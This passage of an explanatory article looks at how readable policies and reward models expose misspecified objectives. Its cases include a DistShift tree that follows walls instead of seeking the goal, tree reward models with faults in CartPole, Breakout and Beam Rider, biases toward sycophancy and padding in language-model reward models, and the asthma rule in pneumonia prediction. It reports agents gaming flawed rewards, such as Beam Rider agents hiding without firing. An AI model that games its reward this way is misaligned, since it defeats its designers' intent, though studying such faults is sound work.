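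Emunds and colleagues use a better rule in NEXUS, a system in which a short readable program chooses among neural networks, each trained for one skill. In their fully readable version for Seaquest, the program surfaces if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. Otherwise it fights if an enemy is close, goes for a diver if one is available, and fights if neither applies. The NEXUS agents rescued more divers than the conventional ones and also scored more points, which is further evidence that Seaquest's score and its stated aim are largely compatible. But these results took more than a better rule, since each skill also had its own reward and training.

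Editing a rule also leaves the reward unchanged. That didn't matter in Pong, but if a reward favors the wrong behavior, an edited program is safe only until someone trains it further on the same reward or replaces it with a fresh copy of the same network. Correcting the reward changes which behavior training reinforces, so it can improve behavior in situations that no editor thought of.

A corrected reward can also go wrong. In Skiing, another Atari game, Delfosse and colleagues wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags. They then had to reward speed as well to get it moving down the slope.

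Emunds and colleagues also tried correcting the reward without the rest of their system. They trained ordinary agents on the same skill rewards, combined using equal weights, weights chosen by a language model, or a readable program that switched between the rewards during the game. All three versions performed much worse than NEXUS in both games. In Seaquest, the agents learned single skills, such as surfacing or rescuing divers, but could not coordinate them.

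A developer can now edit the score itself. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents find the same shortcut in the Kangaroo of *JAXtari*, their rebuilt collection of Atari games, as in the original. They suggest penalizing violent actions such as punching as one possible change. A penalty would make fighting on the bottom floor less attractive, but it would also apply when the kangaroo punches monkeys to clear her way. An agent might then learn to avoid the monkeys by never starting the climb.

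## MiniGrid DistShift: a tree that followed the wall instead of seeking the goal

The Seaquest program lacked a rule for approaching divers, and a much smaller policy has a similar gap. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree to cross a small grid to a goal. The tree consistently reached the goal, but none of its rules refers to it. The reward was sound, so the fault is a shortcut, as in Pong. Unlike the Pong tree, which was a copy of a neural network, this tree is the policy that training produced.

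### The grid

DistShift belongs to MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning research. In the standard layout below, # marks a wall, A the agent's starting cell, L lava and G the goal.

```
#########
#A.LLL.G#
#..LLL..#
#.......#
#.......#
#.......#
#########
```

Cells are numbered as in Jueng's grid, with the outer wall as row 0 and column 0. The agent starts at (1,1) facing east, and the goal is at (1,7). Stepping into lava ends the episode. The goal and the lava are in the same cells every episode.

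The agent can turn left, turn right or go forward. Marton and colleagues gave it a 3×3 window, which covers the cells immediately to its left and right and the two rows of three cells in front of it.

According to the Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift* page, failure earns 0 and success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit). The default limit is 252 steps. The shortest route takes 13 steps, including turns, and earns 0.954.

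### Training a tree by gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a model's numbers, each in the direction that improves the result. Decision trees don't suit this method because moving a threshold slightly usually changes no decision, so the gradient is zero. Occasionally, a small move flips a decision completely.

The method that Marton and colleagues devised, SYMPOL, gets around this with two sets of calculations. Each test in the tree holds a score for every input and a threshold for every input. The test uses only the input with the highest score. It compares that input's value s with its threshold τ by computing

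round(σ(s − τ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, if s is 1.5 and τ is 1.2, σ(0.3) is 0.574, which rounds to 1. The agent acts on the rounded value, so it follows a single path through an ordinary tree. Training updates the tree as if there were no rounding, using the slope of σ, which is 0.24 here rather than zero. This technique, called a straight-through operator, is also applied to the choice of the highest-scoring input.

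The direction of improvement comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent acts for a while, and a second model, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each state. If an action turns out better than the critic expected, its advantage Â is positive, and training makes the action more likely. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â),

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, training gains nothing by making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely in one update, which discourages abrupt changes.

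This caution matters more for trees than for networks, because changing the test at the top of a tree can redirect every decision below it. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience before each update as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount, and enlarges its batches at the same rate. With a fixed batch size, its normalized score on five control tasks fell from 0.988 to 0.372. The critic can stay a neural network because only the tree chooses actions. Using the same architecture for the actor and the critic cut the score to 0.080.

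The trees start with 127 tests and 128 leaves. Pruning then removes branches that no state can reach, which leaves the behavior unchanged. For instance, if a wall occupies a cell, a later test for lava in that cell is redundant. Marton and colleagues contrast this with trees copied from networks, which often perform worse than the networks.

### What the tree does

The published DistShift tree has only three tests. In paraphrase:

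```
if the cell diagonally ahead on the left is empty:
    if lava is directly ahead:
        if the cell on the left is empty:   turn right
        else:                               turn left
    else:                                   go forward
else:                                       turn left
```

On the standard grid, these rules produce the following run.

| Cell | Facing | Diagonally ahead on the left | Action |
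|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | East | Wall | Turn left |
| (1,1) | North | Wall | Turn left |
| (1,1) | West | Wall | Turn left |
| (1,1) | South | Empty | Forward four times, to (5,1) |
| (5,1) | South | Wall | Turn left |
| (5,1) | East | Empty | Forward six times, to (5,7) |
| (5,7) | East | Wall | Turn left |
| (5,7) | North | Empty | Forward four times, onto the goal |

The agent goes down the left-hand wall, along the bottom and up the right-hand wall, and the goal happens to be at the end of this path. Marton and colleagues describe the rule as keeping an empty space on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall. They also found that the agent had learned to avoid stepping into lava but not how to get around it.

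This happens because the rules can trap the agent in a loop. Suppose the agent is following the wall on its right and meets lava straight ahead. It turns right and faces the wall. The cell diagonally ahead on its left is now also wall, so it turns left and faces the lava again. It repeats these two turns until time runs out. The loop never occurs on the training grid because the route along the bottom stays clear of the lava.

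Almost none of this was visible in the reward. SYMPOL averaged 0.939 on DistShift and a neural network 0.951, each over 25 test runs from five separate trainings. A single failure would have pulled the average below 0.92, so every run must have succeeded. The published tree takes 19 steps, which earns 0.932. From that score, a developer would conclude at most that the route was a little long.

### Moving the goal and the lava

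To confirm their reading, Marton and colleagues put the same agent into grids with the goal and lava in random places. In one of the two failures they show, the agent follows the wall and gets stuck at the lava. In the other, it walks past the goal before getting stuck at the lava.

The agent can walk past the goal because the first test checks only whether the cell diagonally ahead on the left is empty. A goal there fails the test just as a wall does, so the agent turns left. If the way is clear, it then steps forward, which puts the goal immediately to its right, in a cell that no rule checks.

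Moving the goal by one cell can make the agent fail. With the goal at (1,6) instead of (1,7), the agent comes up the right-hand side, sees the goal diagonally, turns left and steps to (2,6), directly below the goal. There it alternates forever between facing west, toward the lava, and facing north, toward the goal, without ever stepping onto the goal to finish the task.

Some other goal positions would hide the fault. If the lava stays where it is, the goal could move to 27 other free cells, and tracing the rules by hand shows that the agent would still reach it in 11 of them, all next to the outer wall. A developer who moved the goal once at random would therefore have a 59% chance of seeing a failure, which would rise to 94% with three different cells.

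The environment includes an even simpler test. The Farama Foundation's page describes two variants of DistShift, designed for training an agent on one and testing it on the other. The second variant keeps the goal in place but moves the lower strip of lava to the bottom row, across this agent's path. The agent would get stuck at (5,2) on its first run.

### The retrained tree

Marton and colleagues then trained a new tree on grids with random goal and lava positions, a technique known as domain randomization. The new tree has seven tests, four of which look for the goal:

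```
if the goal is on the left:                  turn left
else if the goal is on the right:            turn right
else if a wall is two cells ahead:
    if the goal is diagonally ahead on the right:
        if lava is on the right:             turn left
        else:                                go forward
    else if the goal is directly ahead:      go forward
    else:                                    turn left
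else if lava is directly ahead:              turn right
else:                                        go forward
```

The agent still doesn't plan a route. It mostly follows a path one cell in from the wall until the goal comes within reach, then turns toward it. On the original grid this takes 16 steps, three fewer than before.

The Seaquest program left open whether a rule was missing because the agent never received the necessary input. In DistShift, the new tree shows that the agent could see the goal all along. It never needed to check for the goal during training because the goal was always in the same corner.

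Marton and colleagues report that the new tree solves the randomized grids and has learned to avoid lava. They show two successful runs but give no success rate. The tree's rules still contain two faults, which is a reason for some caution.

The first is the same back-and-forth turning as before, in a new place. Suppose the agent is at (4,2) facing east, with lava at (4,3). It turns right, finds a wall two cells ahead, turns left and faces the lava again. The agent usually has a wall two cells to its right on its patrol, so lava on the patrol route can trap it.

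The second is more serious. Suppose the agent is at (4,2) facing south, with the goal in the corner at (5,1) and lava at (5,2). A wall is two cells ahead and the goal is diagonally ahead on the right, so the tree checks for lava on the right. There is none, so the tree moves the agent forward without checking the cell in front, and the agent steps into the lava. It could have reached the goal safely through (4,1).

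How often these situations arise depends on where the lava is in the random grids. The second requires a particular arrangement of goal, lava and agent, so a handful of random test runs could easily miss it. Someone reading the tree to check that it tests for lava before each "go forward" would find it in a minute or two.

### Would the fault have gone unnoticed in a network?

Marton and colleagues write that policies without a readable form behave the same way, and that the fault might then go unnoticed and would take external methods or complex test cases to find. They give no failure rates for the neural networks. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton's doctoral thesis (2026), repeats the case almost unchanged and gives none either.

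Neural networks plausibly fail too. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes neural agents trained to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agents learned to go to that corner whether or not the cheese was there. They tended to do this even when the training mazes sometimes put the cheese a short distance from the corner.

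But that result also weakens the claim that such a fault is likely to go unnoticed. The researchers exposed it by moving the cheese, even though nobody could read the network. Moving the goal in DistShift is no harder, and the second variant was already available.

The case is also weak evidence that a reader would find an unexpected fault. DistShift is based on the lava world in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which was built to test whether an agent can cope when the lava moves by one cell between training and testing. Marton and colleagues chose DistShift for a case study on detecting this kind of failure, knowing that the environment was designed to provoke it. They read the tree before running the altered grids, as far as their account shows, but they already knew what sort of fault to look for.

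An agent stuck beside lava might be unable to recognize the goal, or might recognize it but not know a way around the lava. A failed run would not show which, but the tree shows that both problems are present, because no rule tests for the goal and the only response to lava along the wall undoes itself. The tree also shows that the agent's successes on the training grid depended on the goal being next to the wall.

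However, this diagnosis did not change the repair. Marton and colleagues varied the training grids, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also suggests from behavior alone. The diagnosis would have mattered more if they had repaired the tree by hand, because they would have needed to add a rule for the goal and a way around the lava.

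## Reward functions learned as trees: CartPole, Breakout and Beam Rider

In the cases so far, people wrote the reward, and the reader inspected the policy trained on it. Many goals are hard to write as a formula, so developers often train a model to learn the reward from people's choices between examples of behavior. A learned reward can contain mistakes that nobody wrote, but it exists before any policy does. If developers can read it, they can look for faults earlier than they could in Pong or DistShift.

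Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, trained small decision trees as reward functions. They read the trees and found a fault in each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and playing the Atari games Breakout and Beam Rider.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In preference-based reward learning, a judge sees two stretches of behavior, called trajectories, and picks the better one. The judge is usually a person, although many experiments use a program instead. The model assigns a reward r(x) to every state x and adds up the rewards along each trajectory τ to get a total R(τ). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice, turns two totals into a probability:

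P(τⱼ preferred to τᵢ) = exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ)).

Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the loss

L = −Σ log P(τⱼ preferred to τᵢ),

where the sum runs over all pairs in which the judge chose τⱼ. If the chosen trajectory has a total of 12 and the other has 10, the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.88, and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. With the totals reversed, the probability is 0.12 and the pair adds 2.13.

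The loss measures only how well the rewards explain the comparisons in the data. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, a reward based on either one explains the comparisons about equally well, and the reward model may learn the wrong one. The model has then learned a shortcut, and any policy trained on its rewards will optimize a misspecified reward.

### A tree that gives rewards

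Bewley and Lecue (2022) had already learned tree-structured reward functions from preferences and used them to look for misalignment. Each test in their trees compared one input with a threshold, which suits a few named quantities but not images.

Kalra and Brown use a differentiable decision tree, in which each test gives a probability instead of a yes or no, so that gradient descent can adjust it. At test i, a state x goes left with probability

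pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + b)),

where σ is the S-shaped function that SYMPOL also uses, wᵢ is a list of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and β sets how sharp the test is. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it.

Each leaf holds a reward learned in training. The designer can restrict it to a list of values, such as 0 and 1, or to a range between a minimum and a maximum.

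The finished tree can produce a reward in two ways. The soft output averages the rewards of all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one:

r(x) = Σ P_ℓ(x) v_ℓ,

where P_ℓ(x) is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ and v_ℓ is its reward. The hard output is the reward of the single most likely leaf. Suppose a state goes left at the top test with probability 0.9 and left again at the next with probability 0.8. It reaches that leaf with probability 0.72. If the leaf pays 1 and the others pay 0, the soft output is 0.72 and the hard output is 1. A reader can trace the hard output to two tests, but the soft output depends on the whole tree.

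### CartPole: a reward that left out the track

In CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Kalra and Brown wanted the pole to stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the center of the track. They wrote a program that awarded a point for each step that met both conditions and ranked pairs of trajectories by their points. They trained the reward model using only these rankings, not the points themselves.

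The trajectories came from a cart pushed at random. The pole usually falls long before such a cart leaves the permitted range, so the comparisons contained little evidence that the cart's position mattered.

The tree had three tests and four leaves. Because the reward depended on just two inputs, Kalra and Brown could draw each test as a heat map, with cart position on one axis, pole angle on the other and color showing the probability of taking the left branch. The maps showed that the tree gave a reward of 1 for small pole angles. No boundary appeared near a cart position of 2.4 units, so a cart far off the track would earn the same reward as one in the center if its pole was upright.

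They then trained policies on the learned rewards and scored them by the true reward. The cart started either near the center, as usual, or between 2.35 and 2.45 units from it, right at the limit. The table gives the average score out of 200.

| Reward used in training | Usual start | Start at the track's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
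| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

When started from the edge, policies trained on the tree kept the pole up but let the cart leave the permitted range. The learned reward was the same on both sides of the limit, so moving inward did not increase it. The neural reward model had the same fault. A few unusually good results raised its average to 20.7, while the middle half of results averaged 8.8. Its lower score from the usual start has a different cause. In three of its ten training runs, the policy appears to have lost skills it had already learned.

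Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment", by analogy with a silent bug in a program. The reward is wrong, but a policy trained on it does well in the usual conditions, so its score doesn't reveal the problem. They found the fault by reading the tree, before they had trained any policy. With the neural network, they write, they had to run reinforcement learning first.

That comparison somewhat overstates the tree's advantage. A neural reward with two inputs can also be drawn as a heat map by computing its output for a grid of positions and angles. The map would show the missing boundary just as clearly, without anyone having to read the network's weights or train a policy. The tree's advantage should be greater with more inputs, when a single picture no longer shows the whole reward.

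CartPole also provides little evidence about whether a reader would find an unexpected fault. Kalra and Brown knew that their data was biased, and they explain why before they present the tree. They also knew the true rule because they had written the judge. A developer working with human judgments would have only a general idea of the task, but that might be enough here, since anyone who has seen the track would expect position to matter.

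### Breakout: rewarding missing bricks

Atari games were harder because the input was a stack of four screen images of 84 by 84 pixels. Kalra and Brown used comparisons that Brown and other colleagues had collected for a 2019 study, and the reward model had no access to the game's score. Each test in the tree contained its own small neural network, so nobody could read the test directly.

Kalra and Brown inspected each test in the tree through examples. They sorted game states by how likely the test was to send them left, then compared the states at the two extremes. They call the sorted sequence a synthetic trace. A reader has to guess what distinguishes the two ends.

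In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and each hit earns points. The top test in the tree separated screens with many missing bricks from screens with few, and the tree gave higher rewards for missing bricks. Kalra and Brown found no sign that the tree detected when the ball hits a brick.

The game rewards each brick once, while the tree gives reward at every step for the bricks already gone. This difference hardly matters in ordinary play, because the agent has to hit bricks to remove them. But an agent could keep collecting reward from the tree by keeping the ball in play without hitting anything new. It might even avoid the last brick, since Breakout puts up a new wall once the old one is gone and the reward would drop.

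Kalra and Brown describe this as another silent misalignment, but they evaluated the agents only in the ordinary game, where the two rewards mostly agree. A better test would start the game with half the wall missing. The traces make the fault plausible but do not show that it changes what an agent does.

### Beam Rider: the yellow flash

In Beam Rider, the player shoots at approaching enemy ships. One test in the tree separated screens on which a shot seemed about to hit a ship from screens on which the ship had just been destroyed. The first group went to a leaf with a reward of 1, and the second went to a leaf with a reward of 0.

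The screens with destroyed ships contained a yellow flash. Kalra and Brown found that the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. The reward model had apparently learned to treat the flash as a bad sign. They saw the same pattern after retraining the tree with a penalty for tests that split states unevenly between left and right.

In various runs, agents trained on these rewards moved to one end of the screen and stayed alive without firing. This fits the reading, because an agent has little reason to destroy ships if a hit earns nothing and resembles losing a life.

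It does not prove that the flash was the cause. Agents trained on T-REX, a neural reward model built for the same data, also hid at the edge and never fired. T-REX might have made the same mistake about the flash, or both models might have learned from the comparisons that survival was valuable. Painting the flash out of some screens and seeing whether their reward rises would test this more directly.

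Beam Rider is still the best of the three cases for reading. Kalra and Brown had not planted the fault, and they used the traces to find a specific, unexpected detail of the game. Anyone watching the trained agents would also notice that they never fired, but reading exposed the fault before training, which took 10 million steps for each policy.

Kalra and Brown may also overstate how much the tree helped. They say they could not diagnose T-REX before running reinforcement learning, but a developer can sort screens by the output of any reward model. Screens of destroyed ships at the low end of T-REX's list would have raised the same suspicion. The tree makes the search easier by splitting the reward into a few tests, so a developer can compare the screens at the two extremes of each test.

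### What readability cost

The tree was easy to read only when it was small. Kalra and Brown also built grid worlds in which each cell showed a handwritten digit and gave that digit as its reward. With digits from 0 to 3, a tree with three tests was enough, and its heat maps showed recognizable pen strokes, such as the upright of a 1. With digits from 0 to 9, they used a depth-4 tree with 15 tests. Policies trained on its soft output achieved 97.3% of the best possible return, close to the neural network's 97.7%. However, Kalra and Brown found it hard to say how the tree sorted the digits.

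The hard output, the readable one, earned 92.9% in the larger grid. The losses were mostly greater in the Atari games. The table gives the average game score over the middle half of results.

| Reward used in training | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 12.8 | 94.9 |
| Tree, hard output | 16.6 | 64.1 |
| Tree with balancing penalty, soft output | 29.3 | 30.2 |
| Tree with balancing penalty, hard output | 15.0 | 7.6 |
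| T-REX neural network | 48.9 | 254.9 |

The hard output did worse in three of the four comparisons, and no tree matched T-REX. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards are too sparse. A soft reward rises gradually as the agent approaches a better state, while a hard reward stays flat until the state crosses into another leaf, which gives the agent less feedback.

A developer who wants good performance will therefore be tempted to read the tree in its hard form and train on the soft one. The agent would then maximize a blend of all the leaves, including those the developer had dismissed as unlikely.

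### Showing people imagined behavior

Developers can also look for faults in a reward before deployment without reading it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed ReQueST, a method that generates hypothetical behavior for a person to judge and uses the judgments to correct a neural reward model.

The method first learns how the environment works from random movement. It then searches for four kinds of imagined trajectories: those on which several copies of the reward model disagree, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything a person has already judged. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model trains on the labels. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied.

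Showing the person the trajectories with the highest predicted reward is meant to expose reward hacking. If the person sees something undesirable in them, the label reveals a fault in the reward model and helps correct it.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a task where an agent moved around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training the agent started at the lower left, so ordinary exploration almost never reached the trap. In the test it started at the upper right. Reward models trained only on real trajectories failed to detect the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

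The CartPole reward has the same kind of gap, because the training data rarely showed the cart off the track. ReQueST could generate a state with the cart beyond the limit and its pole upright, and the person would label it as bad. In Beam Rider, a search for the lowest rewards might produce a screen with a yellow flash and a destroyed ship, which the person would label as good. Neither case would require anyone to understand the reward model.

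But the method depends on people being able to judge the trajectories it generates. A setting controls how realistic these must be. In the trap task, ReQueST had to generate positions that the agent could not have reached by ordinary movement. In a car-racing game, it worked best when restricted to realistic driving, partly because strange images are hard for a person to interpret. Reddy and colleagues used simulated users who always gave the correct label, so their results don't show how accurately real people would label the trajectories.

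### Putting a language model's reward into words

Companies train language models on learned rewards too. A reward model scores responses to users' requests, and further training pushes the language model toward high scores. These reward models are large neural networks, and they learn shortcuts. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier attempts to fix them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces some of these faults to the training data. Features such as vagueness and padding had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models but −0.12 with those of people.

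A short tree cannot take raw text as input, but it can use ratings of the text. Li (2025) fitted decision trees to language models' preferences using five human ratings of each response. Such a tree can reveal a bias only if one of the five ratings captures it. More recent methods describe preferences in ordinary sentences, and some look for the relevant features without a predefined list.

Some of these methods analyze the comparisons before anyone trains a reward model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a set of human choices into written principles that a developer can check for bias. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues trained a network to find 32 recurring differences between paired responses, then had a language model describe each in a phrase. These features achieved 67% of a neural reward model's advantage over chance in predicting people's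 choices, with about four active in a typical pair.

The clearest problem Movva and colleagues found was in data from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning response was often toxic. A reward model trained on this data would learn to favor harmful answers. When they relabeled the harmful examples, safety on a standard benchmark improved by 37%, with no loss of general performance.

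Researchers examine a finished reward model by describing a possible bias in words, then editing responses to test for it. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) gave a language model responses with their scores and had it suggest features that seemed to raise the score. Other language models added or removed each feature while changing as little else as possible. The researchers counted a feature as a bias if it raised the reward but made a separate AI judge less likely to prefer the response.

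They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time ranked first in a major ranking of reward models. The search produced 17 candidates, and 10 passed the final tests. One was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it partly by luck, because a typo in one of the sampled responses led the language model to propose spelling errors, then repeated words, then extra spaces. The reward model penalized the first two and rewarded the third.

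Ten of the 17 suggested biases were confirmed, but that figure doesn't show how many biases the search missed. To study misses, Wang and colleagues planted three known biases, toward responses that open with words like "Sure", contain section headings or contain lists, and checked whether the first round of suggestions included the right one. It often did, even when random noise in the scores nearly hid the bias. The share of sampled responses with the feature mattered more than the noise, and the search did best when many responses had it and many did not. The team ran only ten trials per condition and gives no overall hit rate. In the search on Skywork-V2-8B, only 7 of 20 topics yielded any candidates, which they take as a sign that more biases remain.

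He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tested explanations more strictly. They trained a language model to give reliable reasons why a reward model preferred one response to another, then checked each reason in two ways. Adding the behavior named in the reason to the losing response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the winning response should lower the winner's score. Across three reward models, between 38% and 48% of the reasons passed both checks. The pass rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without special training, and 19% to 23% for an older method that used a fixed list of attributes. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter would pass. More than half of the trained model's explanations were therefore unreliable.

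He and colleagues used 50 pairs of responses to identify six suspected biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. The biases include padding, needlessly confident wording and repeating the user's details back to them. These overlap with the length, overconfidence and sycophancy that Fein and colleagues measured. But the explainer's training data included collections of known reward-hacking patterns, so it had some prior information about what to look for.

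The diagnosis was still useful. He and colleagues added the suspected biases to responses that people had rejected and trained RM-Mistral-7B to keep ranking those responses lower. Its score on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. Its score on a test of general judgment fell slightly, from 63.5 to 62.2.

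People can also correct a written account of their preferences. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), about 900 participants chose between films or between courses of action in moral dilemmas. After each choice, they saw what the model had inferred about their tastes and could edit it. Their edits improved the model's predictions of later choices. But correcting statements about one's own preferences is easier than finding an unknown bias in a model trained on thousands of other people's choices. The descriptions also covered chatbot responses poorly, with fifteen written dimensions capturing only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with roughly 14% to 17% from ten dimensions for films and moral dilemmas. Much of the missing variation may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences, but a bias that lies in it would not appear in the description.

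## The pneumonia model: asthma as a sign of low risk

A model can learn a misleading rule even when every record in its data is accurate. In the 1990s, a team centered on the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, a list of readable rules, included the rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk of dying.

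### Predicting who could go home

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia. About 11% of them died in the hospital. Each record had 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

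*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. Each rule tests one or more features and predicts low or high risk. For example, one rule assigns low risk to patients under 23 whose blood oxygen is above 47.5. If rules conflict, the model uses the prediction whose rules have the greater total strength.

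Sending home a patient who then dies is much worse than admitting one who would have recovered anyway, so the program weighted the first error more heavily. At 30 times the weight, the rules marked 1,521 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died. This met the clinicians' requirement of about 1% mortality in the low-risk group.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) made widely known the rule that asthma is a sign of low risk in pneumonia patients. Doctors would expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous. But according to the paper, hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If doctors had followed the rule and sent asthmatics home, those patients would have lost the care that had lowered their death rate.

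The team had also trained a neural network, which was more accurate, but decided it was too risky to use. Caruana and colleagues reason that the network must have learned the asthma pattern too, since it learned from the same data. The team knew several ways to remove that pattern, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they worried more about patterns they had not found. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive care, and the network might then recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. This model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct the weight by hand.

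This account is retrospective. Caruana worked on the original study, but neither of the 1990s papers mentions the asthma rule, and the 2015 paper gives no figures for how many asthmatics went to intensive care or how many died. The explanation is plausible, but the published evidence does not confirm it.

The team gave up less accuracy than the story may suggest. In the 1997 comparison, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, found a larger gap in a second set of 2,287 patients. They measured AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with a bad outcome than to one without. The network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774, but a set of 35 rules scored 0.851, not significantly worse than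 the network.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

To decide whether a patient can stay at home, a doctor needs to know

P(death | the patient's features, treatment at home).

The models learned

P(death | the patient's features, the treatment that hospitals gave such patients).

The two probabilities are close when treatment makes little difference. They are far apart for patients whom hospital care saves, and those are the most important ones for the model to identify.

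These models are trained to predict recorded deaths, a misspecified target that serves the same purpose as a reward function, although the models are not agents. The asthma rule predicts those deaths correctly, so a reader can object to it only by knowing what the designers wanted, as with punching monkeys in Kangaroo.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that their approach assumed that patients at very low risk of death in the hospital would also be at very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have produced better data, but they rejected such a trial as unethical because it would send some severely ill patients home. The asthma rule identified a specific group for whom the assumption was likely to fail.

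The 2005 study used a better target. It included patients treated at home and counted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions, as well as death, as bad outcomes. Admitting an asthmatic to intensive care with respiratory failure would now count as a bad outcome, but admitting one as a precaution would not. Following the network's predictions would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, including 132 who had been treated in the hospital. To estimate the effect, Cooper and colleagues still had to assume that these 132 patients would have done just as well at home.

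### Why the test patients could not reveal the fault

The test patients were a random sample from the same hospitals as the training patients. The asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care and had also survived more often than other patients, so the asthma rule made the test predictions more accurate. Removing the rule would, if anything, have lowered the test score.

A larger test set from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Neither would a separate score for asthmatics, because the predictions for them would have matched their outcomes. The 15 deaths among the 1,521 low-risk patients occurred after hospital treatment, so nobody could tell from the data how many would have died at home. Caruana (2017) argued in a talk that even a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data, would not be safe to use until an expert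 had understood and edited it.

A different behavioral test could have exposed the rule. A tester could take patients' records, change asthma from "no" to "yes", raise the count of diseases by one (because that count includes asthma), and see whether the predicted risk fell. This test also works on a neural network, and repeating it for all 46 features would take little compute. But someone with medical knowledge would still have to decide which changes in predicted risk were wrong, just as when reading the rules.

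A clinical trial might also have revealed the fault, but only by putting patients at risk. Cooper and colleagues had suggested giving randomly chosen doctors access to a model's advice, then comparing how their patients fared with those of other doctors.

### One curve for each feature

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, which gives each feature its own curve. The model adds up the heights of the curves to get the log odds of death:

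log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ sets the overall level of risk, and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. The last sum covers selected pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and each pair can be drawn as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

A person reads the model by checking whether risk rises and falls where it should on each curve. Asthma has only two values, so its curve is a single step. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted additive models to the same data and found that a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, this lowers the risk to 8.2% (the odds fall from 0.111 to 0.089).

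The curves come from many small decision trees, each using one feature. After fitting these, the algorithm looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error. The pneumonia model had 46 single-feature terms and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 resampled versions of the data to show how uncertain each curve was.

| Model | AUC on the 4,352 test patients |
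|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so it would be roughly level with the additive model. More recent comparisons also show little or no loss of accuracy from using an additive model. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a modern additive model and a neural network both had an AUC of 0.843 on 88,413 people, and the best alternative reached 0.844.

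### Other suspect curves

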